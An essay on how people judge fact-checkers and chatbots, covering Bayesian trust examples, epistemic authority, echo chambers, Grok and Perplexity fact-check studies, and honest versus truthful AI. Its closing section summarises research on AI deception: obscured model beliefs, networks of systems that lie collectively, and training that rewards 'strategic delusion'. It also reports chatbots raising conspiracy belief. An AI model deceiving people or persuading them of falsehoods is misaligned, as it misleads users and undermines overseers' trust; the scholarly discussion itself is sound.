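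People know most public facts only from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. This is a serious objection to separating disputes over facts from disputes over authority. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) writes that laypeople judging scientific claims "mostly judge what to believe by judging whom to believe". If the same is true of claims about unemployment and elections, two people who trust different sources will come to believe different things, and their dispute over whom to trust will become a dispute over what is true.

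### One verdict and two readers

Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief, shows how this can happen to people who reason correctly. Suppose Anna and Ben hear a claim from a politician in Ben's party, and each gives it a 0.5 chance of being true. A fact-checker then rates it "false". How far each should change their mind depends on how often they think this checker rates false claims "false", and how often they think it gives true claims that rating.

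Anna thinks the checker says "false" about 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. Out of 100 such claims, 50 true and 50 false, she expects 45 of the false ones and 5 of the true ones to get that verdict. So she expects 5 of the 50 claims rated "false" to be true, and her belief in this claim drops from 0.50 to 0.10. Ben also thinks the checker catches 90% of false claims, but he thinks it says "false" about 80% of the true claims his party makes. He expects 45 false claims and 40 true ones to be rated "false". So he expects 40 of those 85 claims to be true, and his belief hardly changes, dropping from 0.50 to 0.47.

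People who start with the same belief about a claim, hear the same verdict from a fact-checker and make no mistakes in reasoning can still end up disagreeing about the claim, because they disagree about how much to trust the checker.

Suppose they then read a document, perhaps an official record, that both consider nine times more likely to exist if the claim is false. Each should now multiply the number of false claims by nine. Anna's 5 true claims against 45 false ones become 5 against 405, which gives a probability of about 0.01 that the claim is true. Ben's 40 against 45 become 40 against 405, which gives about 0.09.

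| Stage | Anna's belief in the claim | Ben's belief in the claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After the verdict "false" | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| After a document both trust | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| After the same document, if Ben distrusts it too | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

When Anna and Ben see evidence they both trust, the gap that the verdict opened between them shrinks by almost four-fifths. Ben's opinion of the checker doesn't change, and his odds on the claim are still eight times Anna's. But both now think the claim so unlikely that their disagreement about the checker hardly matters.

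In these figures, the document and the verdict count as separate evidence. If the checker relied only on the document, anyone who has read it can ignore the verdict, and Anna and Ben should both end up at 0.10. That is a good reason to publish sources, and it fits the finding that people trusted a note with reasons slightly more than a flag without them.

In the last row of the table, Ben thinks the document's source is as slanted as the checker, so the document barely changes his belief, while Anna's falls as much as before. The same evidence leaves them further apart. More documents could still persuade Ben, because he thinks such documents are slightly more likely when the claim is false. Nineteen of them would lower his belief about as much as the one he trusted, provided he thought they were independent of one another. If he thought one crooked office wrote all nineteen, they would lower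 it little more than the first did.

### Reliability and entitlement

Ben's figure of 80% is a factual claim, since someone could in principle find out whether the checker calls true claims from his party "false" that often. His dispute over the checker's authority therefore depends on one over the facts, and the testimony objection holds for people like him.

However, the calculation doesn't include who is entitled to give a verdict. Omar could accept Anna's figures, lower his own belief to 0.10 in response to the verdict, and still object that nobody appointed PolitiFact. Testimony ties the facts to a fact-checker's *reliability*, but not to its entitlement to rule.

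The two disputes are partly connected. Somebody who thinks a fact-checker is usually wrong has an excellent reason to say it shouldn't have the job. Objecting to its authority is a much weaker reason to think it is usually wrong. At most, Omar might argue that an organisation nobody can remove is likely to get careless.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) describes an authority over belief that gives nobody power over anything else. In her account, an authority's belief replaces my own reasons rather than being added to them. A patient who has read two articles about her rash accepts the dermatologist's diagnosis instead of averaging it with what she read. She is justified in doing so if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the dermatologist than by working it out herself.

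Zagzebski's kind of authority depends on the believer's own judgement, unlike a court's, which binds defendants whatever they think of the judge. PolitiFact can therefore have this authority for Ruth but not for Carl. Omar could defer to PolitiFact about what the states had certified and still deny it any say over what happens on Threads. Some philosophers prefer to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions we weigh with everything else we know. A fact-checker that publishes its sources for readers to judge seems to want that role, but a reader who sees only the warning label has much less to weigh.

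According to Watson (2025), Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argue that nobody has expert authority unless the public appraises them as an expert. If they are right, public distrust can itself take away an expert's authority, and a fact-checker could lose its authority without making an error. Watson raises three objections to this view, one of them about the public's ability to evaluate what experts claim.

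### When distrust is reasonable

Ben's 80% might be a fair estimate or a prejudice. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can tell which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice usually can't follow the technical arguments, which led the philosopher John Hardwig to call reliance on experts "blind". Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have his own reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones.

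Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for deciding which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Even a listener who can't judge the arguments can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman warns that a quick and polished reply is a much weaker sign of expertise, since people can learn to sound well informed.

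Bias is often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Readers may reasonably consider that Meta was one of PolitiFact's largest sources of revenue. But Meta's money gave PolitiFact a reason to produce many ratings, and no obvious reason to favour either party. Republican critics are concerned about political sympathy. Goldman's account implies that a novice would struggle to detect this bias if the whole profession shared it, because any other fact-checkers he consulted would have it too.

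He thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see who was right. Some political claims can be checked this way, but many can't, because nobody can directly observe something like the unemployment rate.

Unlike Goldman's novice, who has no opinion he is willing to rely on, Carl judges the fact-checker against what he already believes, which is how scientists judge one another's competence. Suppose he is 90% sure that a claim is true and thinks the checker is equally likely to be as reliable as Anna thinks or as slanted as Ben thinks. The checker then rates the claim false. Given what Carl believes, a slanted checker had an 81% chance of giving that verdict and a reliable one only an 18% chance. By Bayes' rule, his confidence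 that the checker is reliable should fall from 50% to 18%, while his belief in the claim should fall only from 90% to 82%. Someone who had thought the claim 10% likely to be true would lower her confidence in the checker only from 50% to 48%.

So Carl can lose most of his trust in a fact-checker over one verdict without being irrational, and people can think less of whoever made a decision they disagree with, as they did in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Whether Carl is being *reasonable* depends on where his 90% came from. A county clerk who counted the ballots herself is entitled to think less of a fact-checker that gets her county wrong. If Carl got his 90% from a radio host, he is using the host to judge the fact-checker, and he ought to ask how reliable the host is.

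Anderson offers tests that don't depend on what the reader already believes. She asks whether people have relevant expertise, are honest, and answer criticism. In her example of someone failing the last test, a person who denies evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist names a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

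PolitiFact does fairly well on answering criticism, since it publishes its sources and corrections. It does less well on expertise, because Anderson ranks people by their training and research in the field, and journalists would rank near the bottom on most technical subjects. They can still be good at reporting what the experts think. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement when experts have reached no consensus, so a reader would have some reason to distrust a fact-checker that still gave a confident "false" in such a case.

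Anderson believes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can apply these tests. She is less confident that people do, with good reason. She describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which Americans judged authors with strong academic credentials in climate science. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable" expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86%. Both groups were doing what Carl does. A little of that might be defensible, but very few of them can have known enough about the climate to assess a climate scientist's work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for giving up Goldman's problem.

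### Distrust that arrives before the verdict

Carl may not have chosen his radio host carelessly. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two ways of getting cut off from good information. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from the other side, perhaps because they get their news from like-minded friends. In an echo chamber, they do hear from outsiders but have already learned to distrust them. Nguyen draws on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American broadcaster Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media and gave his listeners reasons to distrust anyone who disagreed with him.

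New information can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may do nothing or make matters worse. Suppose a host tells Ben that fact-checkers call everything his party says "false", whether or not it is. If Ben believes him, the next verdict carries no information, and his belief in the claim should stay at 0.50. If the host persuades him that they say "false" about 90% of his party's true claims and only 60% of its false ones, a verdict of "false" should *raise* his belief to 0.60. The host will also have predicted the verdict correctly.

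Nguyen doesn't think members of echo chambers are simply gullible. Everyone has to trust somebody, and a person who grew up in an echo chamber may conscientiously check new claims against the sources she has always relied on and be led further astray. Such a group can still be wrong in how it counts agreement. Nguyen imagines a believer in the Paleo diet who chooses whom to trust by whether they believe in it too. Their agreement that the diet is good shouldn't impress him, because he chose them for that belief.

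Most people who distrust fact-checkers are probably not in this position. Someone who learned nothing from fact-checkers' verdicts should ignore their labels, but the labels Martel and Rand tested had some effect even on the most distrustful. Some of them may have judged the headline for themselves, but members of a completely closed echo chamber would find that difficult too if they trusted the headline's source.

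### Claims with no clear answer

Anna and Ben's percentages depend on the assumption that every claim is either true or false. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, accuse fact-checkers of making the same assumption about politics, where it often doesn't hold. They object that fact-checkers give a single rating to a statement containing several facts and rate predictions before anybody can know the outcome. In their view, both practices presuppose that facts are unambiguous and leave politicians nothing to argue about.

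Suppose someone claims that crime has doubled because the mayor cut the police budget. Suppose also that crime rose by 60%, the mayor did cut the budget, and criminologists disagree about whether the cut made any difference. Two honest editors could agree on all of this and still rate the claim differently, because the evidence doesn't determine how much the exaggeration should count or how to treat the word "because". A reader who objects to an editor's rating is rejecting the editor's right to decide how to weigh the facts, though he will sound as if he is disputing the facts themselves. This right is close to what Hart called scorer's discretion.

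The objection to predictions doesn't apply to every claim worded as one. The Threads post's claim that "22 states *will not* be certifying the election" is worded as a prediction, but the states had already certified their results by early January 2025, so PolitiFact could check it against the record.

In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replies that Uscinski and Butler generalised too far and offered no figures to support some of their anecdotes. Her own study found fact-checking to be highly consistent. If the facts were as unclear as Uscinski and Butler suggest, we would expect different fact-checkers to disagree more. She also points out that some political deception is unambiguous, and that fact-checking is useful as long as such deception continues.

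Agreement among fact-checkers is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) replies to Amazeen that shared political biases could produce agreement just as easily as shared access to the truth. He adds that Amazeen ignores the difference between verifiable facts and predictions or disputed claims about causes.

Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Suppose a fact-checker's verdict has lowered the probability Anna gives a claim to 0.10, and a second checker also says "false". If the second checker is as reliable as the first and makes its mistakes independently, her probability should drop to about 0.01. If it copies the first or makes all the same mistakes, her probability should stay at 0.10,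 however many more checkers like it agree.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the general principle behind this is false. An example in Nguyen shows why it might be. Most scientists who accept climate change haven't analysed the data and rely on the specialists, but they are good judges of which specialists to rely on, so their agreement is some evidence that the specialists are reliable. Similarly, a newspaper that repeats PolitiFact's verdicts adds some weight to them if it would have noticed and dropped a bad one.

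Amazeen's finding can't refute Uscinski by itself, because shared bias would also produce consistency. Allen and colleagues' study is more useful evidence, because politically balanced groups of laypeople would not be expected to match the professionals so well if the professionals' agreement came mainly from a shared political bias. Bias may still explain part of that agreement, since groups of Democrats came closer to the fact-checkers than groups of Republicans. The study also used articles rather than the politicians' statements that Uscinski and Butler had in mind.

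The same experiment gives Uscinski and Butler some support, because all three professionals put an article in the same category only about half the time. Uscinski and Butler seem to be right about many individual ratings, but wrong if they mean that fact-checking as a whole rests on a mistake. *Fact-checking in journalism* recommends that fact-checkers openly recognise the subjective elements in their work. Doing so would answer part of the criticism, but they might lose some authority with readers who want a plain answer.

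### Disagreements with no shared way to settle them

Ben will give up the claim if he sees a document he trusts, but some disagreements can't be resolved that way. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), argued that ordinary argument works only between people who share enough background beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a deep disagreement, those background commitments themselves clash, so argument can't work and only persuasion is left. One of his examples was abortion, since people can agree about the biology of a foetus and still disagree about its moral status. He added that a quarrel can be bitter, or go on for ever because somebody is stubborn, without being deep.

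Michael Lynch applies the idea to disputes about how to find things out. One person dates the Earth from rocks and another from scripture, and neither can defend their method without relying on it. In *In Praise of Reason* (2012), Lynch tries to resolve such disputes by asking which methods people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it. He thinks they would favour methods that are open to everyone and repeatable.

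Very little of the quarrel over fact-checkers looks like the quarrel over rocks and scripture. Carl and Ruth both think that a state has certified an election when the responsible officials have signed the papers. Even the climate dispute doesn't seem to be deep. Anderson reports that Kahan and colleagues found people of all outlooks willing to defer to scientists but divided over what scientists think. People with hierarchical and individualist values were 56.9% less likely than those with egalitarian and communitarian values to perceive a scientific consensus that temperatures are rising. If the hierarchical individualists had rejected science as a way of finding out, they could have admitted the consensus and ignored it. An article described in *Political Epistemology* (2021) similarly argues that people called "post-truth" care very much about the truth but have got it wrong.

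Claims of election fraud are harder to classify. People who believe that fraud decided the 2020 election may distrust the courts, the officials who ran it and the journalists who covered it, which leaves hardly anyone who could settle the question for them. But they appeal to ballots, witnesses and sworn statements, as their opponents do. The two sides disagree about which witnesses are honest, and in principle evidence could settle that. In practice, each attempt to check a witness relies on another witness, so the dispute may last as long as a deep one would.

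Any deep disagreement between Omar and Ruth may be about authority. If Omar thinks no private organisation should rule on what other people say in public, he is relying on a political principle that Ruth may not share, and they may have no agreed way to settle that disagreement.

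## Do people treat an AI's factual answer as the ruling of another authority?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies. Since March 2025, people on X have been able to tag it under someone else's post and get a public reply, often within seconds. Nobody appointed Grok either, so if Omar thinks no private organisation should rule on what other people say in public, he ought to object to Grok's rulings as much as to PolitiFact's. He could still ask Grok whether a post is true without contradicting himself, because asking Grok a question doesn't give it the right to settle the matter.

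Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. The demand looks real, although Indicator notes that some requests were jokes.

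The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity users. Many Republicans therefore want claims checked for them, whatever they think of professional fact-checkers. The choice of bot can also affect the answer. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated and gave opposite answers, one "true" and the other "false", on 13.6%.

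Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The difference between the two bots is too small to mean much in a sample this small. The versions of Grok offered directly to software developers did better than the bot on X, and about as well as the humans, so the bot's weakness may come more from how X has set it up than from the underlying model.

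Other comparisons also suggest caution. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that the two bots called 21% to 28% of posts true when Community Notes had found them misleading. The bots are weakest on breaking news, when they have little reliable text to draw on. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of how well 15 models predicted PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models had to choose among all six steps of the scale, so some of their errors will have come from misjudging how PolitiFact's editors use their discretion.

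### Witnesses, judges and stooges

People who tag Grok want different things from it. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) collected 41,735 exchanges from August to November 2025, worked out what roles users gave the bot, and had another AI model sort the exchanges by role. The most common role, in about 35% of exchanges, was an "oracle" that supplied information, such as the name of a song. In about 11%, Grok was a "truth arbiter" that someone asked to say which side was right when people disagreed about a claim, such as the rumour that Donald Trump had died in office.

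Only the truth arbiter role resembles a judge's. In another 19% of exchanges, Grok was an "advocate", asked to back one side of an argument. Users often began these requests with phrases such as "isn't it the case that". People who ask this way expect Grok to support their side and haven't agreed to accept an unfavorable answer.

Grok often fails Gibson's test of legitimacy, which is whether people who lose a decision still accept the decider's right to make it. In about 12% of exchanges, Grok took a position the user opposed, and the user often argued with it. Some users called it a mouthpiece for Musk, while others said the left or the mainstream media had captured it. Fact-checkers commonly face the same complaints. However, a user who accepts an unwelcome answer may post nothing more, so public threads probably overstate how often people reject such answers.

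Musk has disputed both the content of a Grok answer and the standing of the sources behind it. In June 2025 a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and it replied that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a ‘major fail’ after it highlights political*, Musk called this "objectively false" and complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He added, "Working on it." As Grok's owner, Musk can change the chatbot, while Carl can only complain when he dislikes a PolitiFact verdict.

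A reply from Grok is an ordinary post, without the declarative force that PolitiFact's verdicts had on Facebook. Mei and colleagues also found that half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 earlier requests and found that 76.8% of the users had tagged the bot only once. Most of them can't have been treating it as an authority they regularly turned to for rulings.

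X also lets AI supply information without ruling on whether it appears on a post. Since September 2025, automated writers have been able to draft Community Notes, but contributors must still approve each draft. Indicator reports that automated writers' share of the notes X publishes grew from 11% in December to about 18% in early January.

### The same fact-check with and without a name

Counts of requests don't measure whether people believe the answers, so Renault and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Chatbots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

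This comes close to measuring an authority dispute directly. Suppose an unsigned fact-check lowers belief in a false post by 20 points in both parties, but the same text with Grok's name on it lowers belief by 24 points among Republicans and 14 among Democrats. (These figures are invented.) The evidence is the same in both versions, so the 10-point gap must come from how the two parties respond to the name.

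The name can matter, though, either because people doubt the chatbot's accuracy or because they doubt its right to rule. A Democrat who thinks Musk's company slants Grok's answers has reason to expect more errors from it, like Ben, who thought the fact-checker called most of his party's true claims false. This dispute is about reliability, and checking Grok's record could in principle settle it. A person who objects to *any* chatbot ruling on people's posts should discount Perplexity as well. The experiment found no party split over Perplexity, so that objection is either rare or about equally common in both parties.

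In 2025 a bot's name seems to have been a poor guide to its answers. Grok and Perplexity agreed with human fact-checkers about equally often, and both were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. *AI’s Political Architecture* describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which Americans judged different models' answers to contentious political questions and rated Grok the most left-wing. PsyPost's *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports a separate study in which Grok's judgements were close to those of its rivals. Republicans who preferred Grok for its politics may have been responding to its reputation, or to Musk's, more than to its answers.

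IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races, While OpenAI Picks* reports on an October 2026 study that made two models choose candidates in nearly 500 American elections. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Choosing a candidate is different from checking a factual claim, and the consumer versions of both chatbots refused to choose when asked directly. But Grok often cited conservative sources, while OpenAI's model often cited Wikipedia and the Associated Press. If the models also rely on different sources when they check claims, a model's name could become a reasonable guide to its verdicts.

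### Chatbots with a slant

If people mostly respond to a chatbot's politics, one that leans the other way should hardly persuade them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots with opposite political leanings on the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news sites and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other did the same for the right. Participants saw examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and most worked out which way it leaned.

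In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned one bot about four of the headlines and the other bot about the remaining four, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight headlines.

| Headline and the bot's verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
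|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot says "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot says "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot says "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The bot's politics made very little difference. They had no detectable effect for false headlines. For true ones, trust rose slightly more when the bot shared the participant's leaning. If we picked one rating at random from participants whose bot shared their politics and one from those whose bot opposed them, the first would be only 11 percentage points more likely than the second to show the larger rise. The difference was clearer when the headline was far from the participant's politics. A conservative may need more convincing that a story flattering to Democrats is true, and a left-leaning bot is not a very credible source for that claim.

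People chose bots by politics when they could. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The party split between users of Grok and Perplexity might be similar. A Republican who always asks Grok might still believe much of what Perplexity would tell him.

Martel and Rand put warning labels only on false headlines, so their results can't separate people who took the fact-checker's word from people who looked again and judged for themselves. The mistakes made by He and colleagues' bots help separate the two. The bots were wrong about 10% to 20% of the time, usually less. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, the headline lost roughly as much trust as a false headline did when the bot was right. People who were judging for themselves should have resisted the wrong verdicts more. This isn't a clean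 test, since the bots probably made their mistakes on harder headlines, and true headlines may have had more trust to lose. People also kept some judgement of their own, because a false headline that a bot wrongly called true gained only a quarter to a half as much trust as a true headline that a bot correctly called true.

This seems to conflict with the party split over Grok, but both results could be right for several reasons. Participants had no feelings about He and colleagues' bots before the experiment, whereas Grok has a famous owner and a history of public rows. The slanted bots also cited professional fact-checkers such as Snopes where they could, which kept both bots fairly accurate. And participants could ask as many questions as they liked. He and colleagues argue that people who can ask for evidence depend less on what they already know about the source and can judge it by its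 answers. However, everyone in these experiments used a bot, so some of the change in trust may have come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

An AI can also gain authority from the sources it cites. In Zhu, Cheng and Chen's *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* (2026), 682 people saw a false partisan story and then an AI's verdict citing a source from their own side, the other side or neither. A source from their own side made the correction more effective when the false story also favoured that side. Whether the story suited their party affected people's opinion of both the AI and its verdict, much as people in Pan and colleagues' experiment judged a decision-maker by the decision it made.

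### Labels that say "AI"

Most older experiments showed people a verdict and said that an AI had produced it, rather than having them use a chatbot. Any effect could therefore come only from what people thought of AI.

Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) showed 645 Americans a post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, then a correction labelled as coming from human experts, an AI, a crowd, or experts working with an AI. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, partisans found a correction less credible when it cleared the other party. The AI and crowd labels reduced this bias, but the human and mixed labels did not.

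The AI label didn't make corrections more credible on average (3.89, compared with 3.86 for human experts), but it made their credibility depend less on which party they helped. The mixed label, which added an AI to the human experts, didn't help, although it should have if people simply thought AI was more accurate. It seems that partisans objected to the human experts, and that adding an AI didn't overcome this objection.

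The other label experiments had differing results. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and focused more on the reputation of the outlet that published the story.

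Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement with*, found almost the opposite. She showed 1,450 Republicans invented posts endorsing real statements by Trump, most of which were false. An AI label reliably reduced how often they reacted to, reposted or commented on the false posts, while a label from independent fact-checkers did not. The effects were small. Taken together, the labels lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%, a relative drop of about 3%.

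| Experiment | News or publication date | Outcome | AI compared with human fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Published 2023 | Credibility of the correction | About as credible overall, with less partisan bias |
| University of Colorado Boulder | News from 2020 and 2022 | Belief in false news | More effective for progressives, about the same for conservatives |
| Horne | Released 2024, published 2025 | Trust in false posts | More effective for people with low trust in news organisations |
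| Hegemann | Published 2025 | Engagement with false posts | More effective for Republicans |

The results may differ because the studies were done at different times. Hegemann mentions a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans *more* likely to share false information. By the time of her own experiment, chatbots were part of everyday life, and she suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. Such a change would fit all the results. But the studies also measured different outcomes, and someone might still believe a labelled story but decide not to repost it. The Colorado experiments, with 370 people in two countries, could also have missed a modest difference among conservatives.

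The brand matters too, because people can imagine an AI as a neutral machine when the label says only "AI" and names no owner. The party split in Renault and colleagues' experiment appeared when the label said "Grok". Among people who distrust fact-checkers, an unnamed AI may therefore have an advantage that a real product would lose once it became known for its politics. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats already saw a left-leaning slant in the models' answers to contentious questions.

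### Arguing with people who believe in conspiracies

Conspiracy believers are a harder test, because many of them already think official sources are lying. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers discuss their theory with a chatbot that tailored its arguments to them. According to Bobek and colleagues' summary, these conversations could substantially reduce belief. This suggests that distrust of official sources does not always stop people from accepting facts.

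The chatbot might have succeeded because people defer to a machine, or because it gave them better evidence than they usually get. If deference were the reason, it should matter whether people know they are talking to a machine. Bobek and colleagues cite work by Chae and Tewksbury in which knowing that an AI had written a fact-check did not necessarily make it less persuasive. That fits the idea that the arguments are mostly what persuades people, but it doesn't by itself rule out deference, since people who defer to AI would also be persuaded when they knew an AI had written the fact-check.

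An argument can persuade people without being true, so a chatbot's success in changing minds doesn't by itself show that the facts won them over. A later preliminary study by Costello and colleagues found that chatbots were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it", and a chatbot arguing for a false theory can't have had the facts on its side. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since making someone more suspicious could be easier than making a believer less so. Still, a person who won't take a fact-checker's word and asks a chatbot for its reasons now depends on the chatbot instead if he can't check those reasons.

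Early chatbots were bad enough at checking headlines for this to matter. The version of ChatGPT in DeVerna and colleagues' *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) called true headlines true only 15% of the time, according to He and colleagues. The slanted bots in He and colleagues' experiments reached at least 80%, but they had web search and instructions written for the task.

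### A popular adviser and an unpopular judge

Americans seem much less willing to let a machine decide what happens to a post. In Martel and colleagues' 2023 survey, an algorithm scored below even a jury of three platform users. Yet fact-checks by chatbots change people's beliefs about as much as fact-checks by professionals do.

These results needn't conflict. People who ask a chatbot whether a post is true need only think that it is likely to be right, or that its reasons are worth reading. Accepting it as a judge would mean letting its answer stand even when they thought it was wrong, which is what Martel and colleagues told their participants to imagine. Many people who find a chatbot useful might refuse to give it that authority.

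The two findings come from different periods, and in 2023 the word "algorithm" may have suggested a hidden system that deletes posts rather than something that answers questions. People might rate a chatbot more highly if it explained its decisions, but they might also rate it lower once they knew which company had made it.

A chatbot can affect what gets corrected in public even if nobody grants it the right to do so. Indicator reports that Zhou and Hou found people requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok arrived on X, compared with the earlier trend. Renault and colleagues also saw fewer proposed notes but don't claim that Grok caused the drop. Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts that attract Grok requests and those that attract notes, and see Grok and notes as complementary. If some users do ask Grok instead of writing a note,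 perhaps 20 people see the answer, and the post goes uncorrected for everyone else.

Omar might like that arrangement because he would get his answer without anyone labeling a post. He would probably object if X began hiding posts because Grok had called them false, even if he had asked Grok about the same posts and believed every answer.

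## Can an honest AI simply report facts?

People who would never agree on an AI's values, such as how it should weigh free speech against public safety, might still agree that it shouldn't lie to them. People disagree less about facts than about values, and evidence can in principle settle the factual disagreements they do have. Training an AI to be honest therefore requires less public agreement than training it to follow a full set of values, which is one reason to make honesty a central aim.

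*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes a cautious version of this argument. It suggests that truthfulness may be a clearer and narrower goal than alignment, which means giving an AI the same goals as the person it works for. The paper includes a table on whether people broadly agree about what would make an AI transparent, explainable, aligned or truthful. Only "truthful" gets a tick, with a question mark beside it.

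Some evidence suggests that people disagree about values. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, once collected principles for an AI from the public and found that they overlapped by roughly 50% in concepts and values with the principles its own staff had written. But the other half may differ because the public thought of different topics, not because it disagreed with the staff.

The disputes over fact-checking make it harder to defend the premise that people agree on facts. Peterson and Iyengar found wide gaps between the parties' answers to factual questions, even when they paid people for correct answers. The premise may well hold for most facts, such as the boiling point of water, but it is weakest on elections, crime and vaccines, where people most want an AI to be neutral.

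How much this damages the argument depends on whether people are disputing the fact-checker's authority or the facts. Omar denies that PolitiFact has the right to rule on the Threads post, but he would happily let an AI tell him that the states had certified the election and where to find the record. Because he objects to the ruling rather than the facts, an AI can still report the facts to him.

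Carl thinks the post is true, and an AI has no neutral way to answer him. A yes or no sides with either Carl or Ruth, who thinks the post is false. "People disagree about this" isn't neutral either, because Ruth thinks there is nothing to disagree about and Carl could quote it as support. If the AI declines to answer, it treats a matter of public record as a matter of taste. Carl and Ruth would probably both support truthful AI, each expecting it to agree with them.

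### Honest and wrong

Honesty means saying only what one believes, and truthfulness means saying only what is true. It isn't obvious that an AI believes anything. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to it the beliefs that best predict its competent behaviour and correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. By that definition, an AI that discusses the Threads post could be in any of four positions.

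| What the AI believes | What the AI says | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states certified the election | The states certified the election | Yes | Yes |
| The states certified the election | 22 states refused | No | No |
| 22 states refused | 22 states refused | Yes | No |
| 22 states refused | The states certified the election | No | Yes |

You can fill in the "Honest?" column without knowing anything about American elections. Carl and Ruth could therefore agree that an AI is honest but disagree about whether it is right, just as Carl might call his sister-in-law honest but misinformed. Honesty is less contested than truthfulness, partly because it is a lower standard. An AI can meet it while sincerely repeating a falsehood, which is no use to someone who wants to know what happened.

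Honesty is also hard to enforce. A developer who wanted a model to lie could make its workings so obscure that nobody could tell what it believed. Evans and colleagues compare large networks of AI systems to a company whose spokeswoman sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. We might reasonably say the company has lied, even though she hasn't.

Evans and colleagues worry that training for honesty could reward false beliefs. Suppose a model earns one point for an answer its raters like and one point for saying what it believes, and the raters want to hear that 22 states refused to certify. A model that believes the states certified can earn only one point, either by saying so or by lying. A model that believes 22 states refused can earn both by saying so. Since training strengthens whatever scores well, it could push the model towards the false belief without anybody intending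 it. They call this "strategic delusion".

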